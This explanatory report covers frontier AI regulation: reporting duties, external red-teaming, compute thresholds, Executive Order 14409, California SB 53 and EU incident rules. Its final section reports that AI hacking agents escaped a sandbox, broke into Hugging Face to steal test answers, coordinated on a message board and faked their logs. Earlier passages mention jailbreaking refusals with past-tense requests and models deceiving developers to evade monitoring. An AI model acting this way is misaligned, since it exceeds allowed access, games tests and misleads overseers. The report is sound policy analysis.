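# Regulatory options for frontier AI: mandatory information sharing, external red teams and confidentiality agreements for sensitive AI work

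## Why do governments want to see, test or restrict AI models before release?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write software, answer chemistry questions, translate contracts and operate a web browser. The developer (the company that trained it) usually sells access to both businesses and the public. Governments want to know what such a model can do before it is widely available, and some want a say in who gets it first. Three tools recur in their laws and in experts' proposals: requiring developers to share information with agencies, having outside testers known as red teams try to misuse the model, and using confidentiality agreements to restrict the model, or findings about it, to chosen people, firms or governments.

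*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, treats frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take a great deal of data and computing power to produce, and many other products are built on them. The models that count as frontier change over time. Newer models have long since overtaken those the report listed in March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

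### How developers build and release a model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds text, images and audio to a neural network, a web of simple connected units. Each time the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer rewards wanted answers, penalises unwanted ones and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, web access and perhaps a filter that blocks dangerous questions or answers. GPT-5, for example, is a model used in the product ChatGPT.

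A company may use a model internally, then offer it to selected customers, then open it to the public. If the public reaches it through a website or a programming interface, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computers. Nobody can recall the model, and users can more easily strip out its safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with harmful requests). A restriction on who gets an open-weight model can therefore work only before release.

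### What misuse means

Misuse means deliberately using a model to help cause harm. The policies discussed here mostly concern cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the quality of the evidence varies considerably across these threats.

The evidence on cyberattacks is fairly direct. AI systems are good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an attacker in. In a contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, one system working on its own found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. Since then, *Trust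 but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026 with Scott Singer as lead writer, has listed among the documented concerns that models have found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who needs to know about it to fix it. A complete ban on AI help with hacking would therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect, which is a large part of the case for giving defenders a head start instead.

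The risk that a model will help someone make biological or chemical weapons is harder to judge. Researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. The natural way to measure it is a trial in which one group gets the model and another gets only the internet. Researchers cannot lawfully ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and infer the risk from the results. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier trials found little or no uplift, but those trials had few participants and used models that soon went out of date. A later trial found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. In a separate test, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory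 protocols. Some experts still think that the need for equipment, controlled materials and difficult procedures would stop most novices.

In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. This is weaker than a finding that the models would help, and it rests largely on the companies' own tests. Governments that must judge how serious the risk is therefore have a reason to examine the models independently.

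### The gap in knowledge and the evidence dilemma

Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but outsiders mostly do not. Some of this secrecy legitimately protects trade secrets and security, but it also makes policymakers depend on what companies choose to tell them. Outsiders cannot close the gap by building a comparable model themselves, because training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Studying the products on sale is not enough either. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so a regulator who examines the public version is examining technology the company has already surpassed.

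Competition may lead even honest companies to test their models less than the public would want. A firm that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who are not its customers.

Even if a developer gives an agency every internal test result, those results may miss a danger. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and testers have got past trained refusals just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. These limits are a reason to have more than one party test a model, though a second tester faces the same difficulties.

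Major legislation also takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best models improve from month to month. For example, several rules apply to models above a certain amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers have since found that models also perform better when they compute for longer while answering, and a training-compute threshold doesn't account for that improvement.

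Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first. Ziosi, like Bengio and colleagues, calls this an "evidence dilemma". The Carnegie report favours rules that produce evidence as they go, under the motto "trust but verify". Companies would design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies would check the claims. Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in June 2025 without endorsing any particular bill. California followed it in Senate Bill 53, its law on frontier AI transparency, which has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

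This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it only partly resolves the dilemma. It works only if the evidence arrives before serious harm does and somebody in government can tell a good safety test from a poor one. Ziosi accepts that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Early choices also tend to last, as Bommasani and colleagues argue from the history of the internet, so even a modest disclosure law can affect what later governments can easily do.

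### How the three tools fit together

Suppose a developer is a month from releasing a new model. Under a reporting rule, it tells an agency that the model exists, how it has tested the model and which results worried its staff. The agency, or the developer at the agency's request, can then bring in an external red team. These are testers from outside the company who act as attackers and try to get real help from the model with, say, breaking into a hospital network. Their results inform the release decision. The developer might put the model on general sale, add safeguards first, or give it only to trusted partners, which are organisations that get access before the public or instead of it.

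An agency cannot test a model it doesn't know about, and an alarming test result changes little if the developer releases the model anyway.

Every step involves confidentiality, for two reasons. A developer will hesitate to show an unreleased model to anyone who has not signed a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that forbids the signer from revealing specified information. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, since a precise account of how a model helped someone work with a pathogen would help others do the same. However, confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking what the testers found or what the agency did about it.

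### Where the ideas came from

All three tools are older than the models they now apply to. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reports on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, civil-society groups and companies, including three from OpenAI. They looked at AI that existed or seemed plausible within five years and asked what they could learn from older fields with dual-use problems, where the same knowledge serves good and bad ends.

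Red-teaming came from military practice and computer security, where an organisation has a "red team" plan and carry out attacks on its own systems, within limits that prevent lasting damage. Sometimes a "blue team" defends. The workshop's participants thought this practice was clearly worth adopting for AI. The report was more tentative about limiting access, which it suggested as a topic for research. Under "central access licensing", customers would use a capability over a network without receiving the code, so the provider could limit how fast they used it and forbid malicious uses in its terms. Companies already sold some AI services this way in 2018, and developers now offer most of their closed models on the same principle.

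Brundage and colleagues also considered sharing the riskiest capabilities only with trusted parties. They based this idea on the centres through which companies share information about cyberattacks. For example, a tool that could be used for automated hacking might be shared only with organisations that had established security routines or agreed to random inspections. They also asked whether governments could monitor the inputs to AI, especially computing hardware, as inspectors monitor fissile material.

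The report also raised doubts about restricting AI. Governments had once tried to control cryptography through export rules, with poor results. Like cryptography, AI consists of algorithms, runs on general-purpose hardware, has a very wide range of legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. The report suggested that similar controls on AI should perhaps be avoided, or at least used with great caution. Well-funded attackers could probably get restricted code by espionage, it argued, so limits would mainly hold back less capable ones. It warned companies against using fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. Some workshop participants thought the concentration of power in a few AI providers was a bigger threat than any other. The report also left open who should conduct red-team exercises and whether such exercises could find most serious weaknesses.

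Five years later the ideas reached government policy, in a mild form. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which Hogan Lovells' *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks* lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments, and three of them matter here:

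- The companies promised internal and external red-teaming of major public releases, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, a model's ability to copy itself, and harms to society such as bias.
- They promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
- They promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, and to limit access to staff whose jobs required it.

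According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, this was the first time that all of these companies had agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. But the promises set no deadline for sharing information, no penalty for failing to share it, and no limit on who could use a model after release. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. White House officials called the promises a "bridge to regulation", and the companies intended them to last until binding rules on the same matters took effect. President Biden later issued an executive order that covered foundation models, but the government has since rescinded it.

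### An order that combines all three

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, combines the three tools (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up the measures described below, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department.

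**Clause (a)** requires the agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) highlights the choice of the NSA, an intelligence agency, over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (Cooley, 2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI by risk are public. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

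The benchmark covers only hacking, which makes it narrower in scope than the 2023 promises. A model that could coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus, but was mediocre at breaking into computers, would fall outside it. A benchmark uses the same tasks for every model, which makes comparison easy, whereas a red team changes its approach as it learns where a model is weak. The order does not mention red-teaming, although the access it provides for would make red-teaming possible.

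The agencies must design a voluntary framework. Its first element, clause (b)(i), lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. This serves the same purpose as reporting, since the government learns of the model before release, but only if the developer comes forward.

Clause (b)(ii) lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The government would therefore get access before the selected companies and well before the public. A developer that offered only a week would still be within the terms. The access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and much of this protects the developer from leaks or misuse on the government's side. The clause does not specify what officials should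 do with the access or what happens if they find something alarming. The framework may settle those points, but the White House finished it in August and had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

Under clause (b)(iii), developers can work with the government to select the trusted partners who get early access. The aim is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 of the order suggests who might benefit. It tells Homeland Security to make it easier for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Whether this head start helps defenders depends on whether, for example, a small hospital can find and patch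 its flaws in the time it gains.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory government licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* presents this as an attempt to reassure companies that feared compulsory vetting. The clause applies only to section 3, so Congress or a state could still create a licence by other means. Companies can also feel unable to refuse a scheme that is formally voluntary, and the headline of *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reflects this suspicion in the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system".

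## Which companies and models should the rules cover?

Any duty to report to an agency or admit outside testers needs a coverage threshold, meaning a level of compute, revenue, spending or capability above which the rule applies. Bommasani and colleagues describe a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. Because risk rises gradually, any threshold can treat two nearly identical models differently. Lawmakers can accept this if the threshold is in roughly the right place, which depends mostly on what they choose to measure.

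### Dataset size and training compute

A rule could cover every model trained on more than a set amount of text, such as ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This would include the largest language models, but also small ones trained on just as much text. None of the laws and proposals compared below uses dataset size as an automatic trigger, though the EU's AI Act lists it among the criteria for covering a model that falls below its compute threshold.

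Training compute reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. For ordinary language models, a simple approximation links the three:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in operations, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

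Training a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³) takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold of 10²⁶ that American laws use. With half the data, the same model needs 6 × 10²⁵ operations and falls below the threshold. A model with only a billion parameters, trained on all 20 trillion tokens, needs 1.2 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of what the first model needs, but a threshold based on dataset size would treat the two the same.

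Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters per token, training on the full dataset would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well below the American threshold but just above the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵.

Proposals differ on which training to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only pre-training, partly to avoid measuring again after every round of fine-tuning. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would create national rules, also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (post-training through rewards) and other substantial modifications. Including these takes more work, but it gives developers less room to keep training out of the count by shifting it to later stages.

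The main attraction of compute is that a developer chooses the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D) in advance, so an agency can ask for a risk assessment before the training run. The agency often can't know what the model will be able to do until afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so the rule burdens few firms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues against relying on capability tests because they can miss failures that nobody anticipated, while a compute count doesn't depend on testers thinking of the right danger.

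However, a threshold based only on compute treats a model trained on novels the same as one trained on genomes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed this by setting a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The state laws that followed have no equivalent lower threshold for biological models.

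### Revenue and spending

Financial thresholds mostly serve to identify developers that can afford to comply. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares universities and start-ups the cost. The obvious gap is that a revenue threshold also exempts a well-funded lab that has no product to sell yet.

The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap by adding up revenue and AI spending over 36 months and including a developer's affiliates. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The revenue test for the first tier is low, about $17 million a year, so spending will usually determine whether a developer qualifies. But a developer must meet both tests, so a lab that had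 spent $20 billion of its investors' money and sold almost nothing would fall outside both tiers.

Some bills base coverage at least partly on a model's cost. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set a combined threshold of 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million in computing costs. Michigan's House Bill 4668, still at an early stage, would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on models in the past year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the Michigan figures as an attempt to cover models like R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 reportedly cost $6 million, although that figure seems to leave out much of the work that led up to it. The effect of a cost threshold also changes over time, because $100 million buys a larger training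 run as computing gets cheaper.

### Measured capability

A capability threshold more directly targets the abilities that governments worry about. A good hacking test will catch a small, cheap model that can break into a hospital network. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach with its classified hacking benchmark. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls such a government benchmark a stronger basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order.

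That is right about accuracy, but the test comes late, after the model has been trained. It also catches only what it measures, and will miss a model that performs below its real ability. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if the criteria are too narrow or major developers decline to take part.

### What the current rules use

| Law, bill or order | Status | Basic threshold | Threshold for heavier duties |
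|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²³ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European AI Office |
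| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; a further tier at $5 billion and $10 billion |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026; voluntary | Classified cyber benchmark | None |

California's law covers a developer once it has begun training a model at 10²⁶ operations, and revenue only determines whether the stricter duties apply (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). Illinois and New York use the same two steps, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that all three laws apply wherever the company is based, as long as its models are accessible to users in the state.

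The European thresholds are lower. At 10²³ operations, a developer must have technical documentation and a copyright policy. At 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also meet requirements for testing, security and incident reporting unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

A threshold of 10²⁵ covers many more models than one of 10²⁶. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so the true numbers may be higher. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

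### Objections to compute thresholds

That projection reflects one weakness of a fixed compute threshold. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, and a threshold meant to cover only frontier models soon covers models well behind the frontier.

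More efficient training causes the opposite problem. If a better method halved the compute needed for a given level of skill, a new model could match the trillion-parameter model's abilities with 6 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 1.2 × 10²⁶. It would fall below the American threshold while being just as dangerous. The threshold can therefore become too low for its original purpose and too high for safety at the same time.

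Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes this worse. The new model benefits from the stronger model's training, but its own compute total does not include that training. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate threshold for distilled models, at $5 million in computing costs, but legislators dropped it. CSIS thinks they probably saw that another technique could produce small, powerful models that the clause would miss. The FRONTIER Act's broad compute count helps with fine-tuning because it includes the modified model's original training run, but on its face it does not cover a new model trained on another model's answers.

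Another gap is the computing that a model does while answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches an obligation to this computing. If two developers trained identical models and one let its model use a hundred times as much computing on each problem, both would have the same obligations under these thresholds.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom argued that small specialised models could prove "equally or even more dangerous" than large ones, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. Lowering the compute threshold would only partly help, because the FRONTIER Act applies to models trained on broad data and designed for general output, and the EU's duties apply to "general-purpose" models. A system trained only on virus genomes could therefore fall outside both, however much compute it used.

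All these thresholds also depend on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the existing regimes rely on developers' own reports, with no independent technical check. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a more determined evader, who spreads a training run over many small clusters that nobody monitors. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but these measures are intrusive and a competent adversary might get round some of them. Such evasion is a bigger worry for an international agreement to restrain AI than for a Californian disclosure law, which mainly covers companies that sell their models openly.

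There is no agreed scientific basis for any particular limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares expert proposals for international agreements and finds that the limits above which they would prohibit training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The lowest limit would prohibit training models like those already on sale.

### How lawmakers can respond

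One answer is to let regulators change the threshold. The European Commission can revise the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and the AI Office can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. The second power lets the Office cover distilled and unusually efficient models, provided it notices them. California considered a weaker measure for SB 53 but left it out of the final text. The attorney general would have reported dangerous smaller developers to the legislature, which would then have had to pass a law to cover them.

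The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, during which frontier compute would grow about sixteenfold at the recent rate. Raising the thresholds keeps older and weaker models from filling up the system. But the official would also have to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Only Congress could do that, which is a serious flaw in the bill as introduced.

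Combining triggers is more promising. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and argues that it should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Compute should identify the models that need a closer look, and capability tests and risk estimates should inform the decisions that follow. *Beyond Training* also keeps compute as an initial screen.

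Most of the objections lose some force if training compute is used only as a screen. Wrongly including a harmless model then means some paperwork and a round of testing for its developer. Wrongly leaving out a dangerous model is worse, so the rules need a second way to cover models, such as the EU's power of designation or a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. Testers can also account for the compute a model uses when it runs by giving it a generous allowance during the test. Dataset size adds little because training compute already reflects it, but it is worth asking what the data contains.

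### Planning around a secret threshold

With a compute threshold, a company can calculate whether a planned model will be covered before it buys the chips. Companies cannot do this under Executive Order 14409, because its threshold is classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies wanted to know early whether models under development were likely to be covered.

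A firm that plans to launch a model in March must allow for up to 30 days of government access if the model is covered and the firm takes part. It can ask officials in advance whether the model is covered, but a half-trained model may score differently from the finished one. Officials want to review models that are close to launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which is when a delay would be most disruptive. A cautious firm would leave a month free that it may not need, while another might promise customers a date and skip a review that its model should have had.

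A critic in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* objects that the secrecy would also keep a company's own researchers from knowing whether the order covers the model they are training, since most lab staff have no security clearance.

The framework that the White House completed in August leaves the question of coverage unsettled. Axios reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. It leaves out open models, including those of Chinese developers. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the models that worry Washington most.

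Smaller American labs that are left out avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model. Firms that did not attend the White House briefing also have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* anticipated. In mid-October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

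The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret, since developers could train a model to pass it and the tasks might reveal which attacks the NSA fears. It could still describe the threshold in general terms, for example as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. A firm could then run its own tests and make a reasonable guess about whether its model meets the threshold.

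## What must developers tell governments, and when?

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to tell the government about a new frontier model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created such a duty in October 2023, which lasted about fifteen months. The binding duties now come from three states and the European Union, and most of them apply when a developer releases a model or when a model does serious harm. Those conditions exclude much of what went wrong in 2026, when models broke into outside organisations' systems during internal tests but injured no one.

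### The federal duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110 applied to companies that were developing a model above its compute thresholds, or intended to. They had to report to the federal government on:

- training runs under way or planned, and the measures that protected them from interference
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

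Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Officials could therefore learn of a model before training started and compare a company's stated plans with the chips it had.

The order took its authority from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies, though the government must generally keep that information confidential. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Using the Act meant Biden did not need Congress to pass a new law. Some Republicans and industry groups objected that Congress had written the Act for defence supply and that it did not cover test results for commercial software, but no court settled the question.

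In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used these powers to make developers report. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required developers to report each quarter on training planned for the next six months. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. His decision shows how quickly a reporting duty can end when it has no statute of its own. Because the reports were confidential, outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything important from them.

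### Before and during training

Suppose a large developer plans a model that will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and expects to sell it in California and Europe. The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. Developers book their chips well in advance, so this one would probably have to notify the Commission before the training run or early in it.

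The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the developer to publish a safety framework, its written policy for assessing and reducing severe risks, rather than give such notice. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, when it uses outside assessors, how it secures the weights of unreleased models and how it responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. It must also follow the framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

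A framework describes how the company handles its models in general, so California officials reading it would learn nothing about the particular model in training. The company also has a lot of freedom over the content, because the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

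The rules on stolen weights differ even more. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. California's statute counts unauthorised access to the weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that excels at hacking, the developer would not have to tell the state until someone was injured or killed. The statute's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that includes damage to property.

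### While only staff use the model

Developers use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them. California is unusual in requiring reports on this internal deployment. Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

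These summaries are confidential. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for them, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know. The statute expressly lets Cal OES share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise state laws that restrict sharing in this way. They argue that internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information important to national security, and that state agencies often lack the expertise and authority to act on it.

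They also warn that requiring companies to report their risk assessments without setting a minimum for them gives companies an incentive to assess less. California partly addresses this by requiring a company's published framework to cover risks from internal use and requiring the company to follow it. But the company still decides how demanding the framework is.

Developers' internal use of their models matters more as those models do more of the work of developing new ones. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. If those models speed up a company's research, the gap between what it has and what the public can see will widen. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists full automation of AI research among the problems that California still has to address. A summary of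 risk assessments need not include how much research the company's models now carry out, or how closely people supervise it. A state that wants to track this would have to ask developers for the information directly.

### At release

A developer in California must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must report basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The system card, a long document that developers usually publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

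Under the statute, a developer deploys a model when it gives the model to a third party to use. An early release to selected customers therefore triggers the report, but giving outsiders the model mainly for evaluation does not.

Nobody in the state government has to read or approve the report. Officials and the public get the same page on the company's website, apart from any redactions. In Europe, by contrast, a signatory of the Code gives the European AI Office a detailed report on its model by the time the model goes on the market, and the public gets at most a summary.

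An advantage of California's method is that anyone can compare what a company did with what it promised. In February 2026 a watchdog group did this for OpenAI's model GPT-5.3-Codex and alleged that the company had broken SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The published documents allowed an outsider to make an accusation but did not settle whether it was true. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already argued that because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

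### After an incident

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

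According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois define the term the same way California does, so an event outside California's definition falls outside all three. The European deadlines below come from Kodama and Chen.

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
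| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

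Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that its model has escaped its control and shut down part of a regional electricity grid, injuring several people. If people are still in danger, California requires the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, by noon on Tuesday. The European report is due on Wednesday, New York's on Thursday, and the report to Cal OES on 16 March.

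Without the injuries, the European deadline would stay the same. But the developer would not have to report to California or New York unless the damage exceeded $1 billion or the model had deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

The reports also differ. A California report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A report under the EU Code must include the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause, and the corrective measures the company has taken or recommends. While an incident is unresolved, the company must also send an update at least every four weeks, followed by a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California allows developers to amend a report when they learn more but does not require them to.

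Penalties also vary. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that failed to report would face no fine under that section. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### The break-ins of 2026

In mid-2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena describe how the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

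METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left each other notes, and that 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

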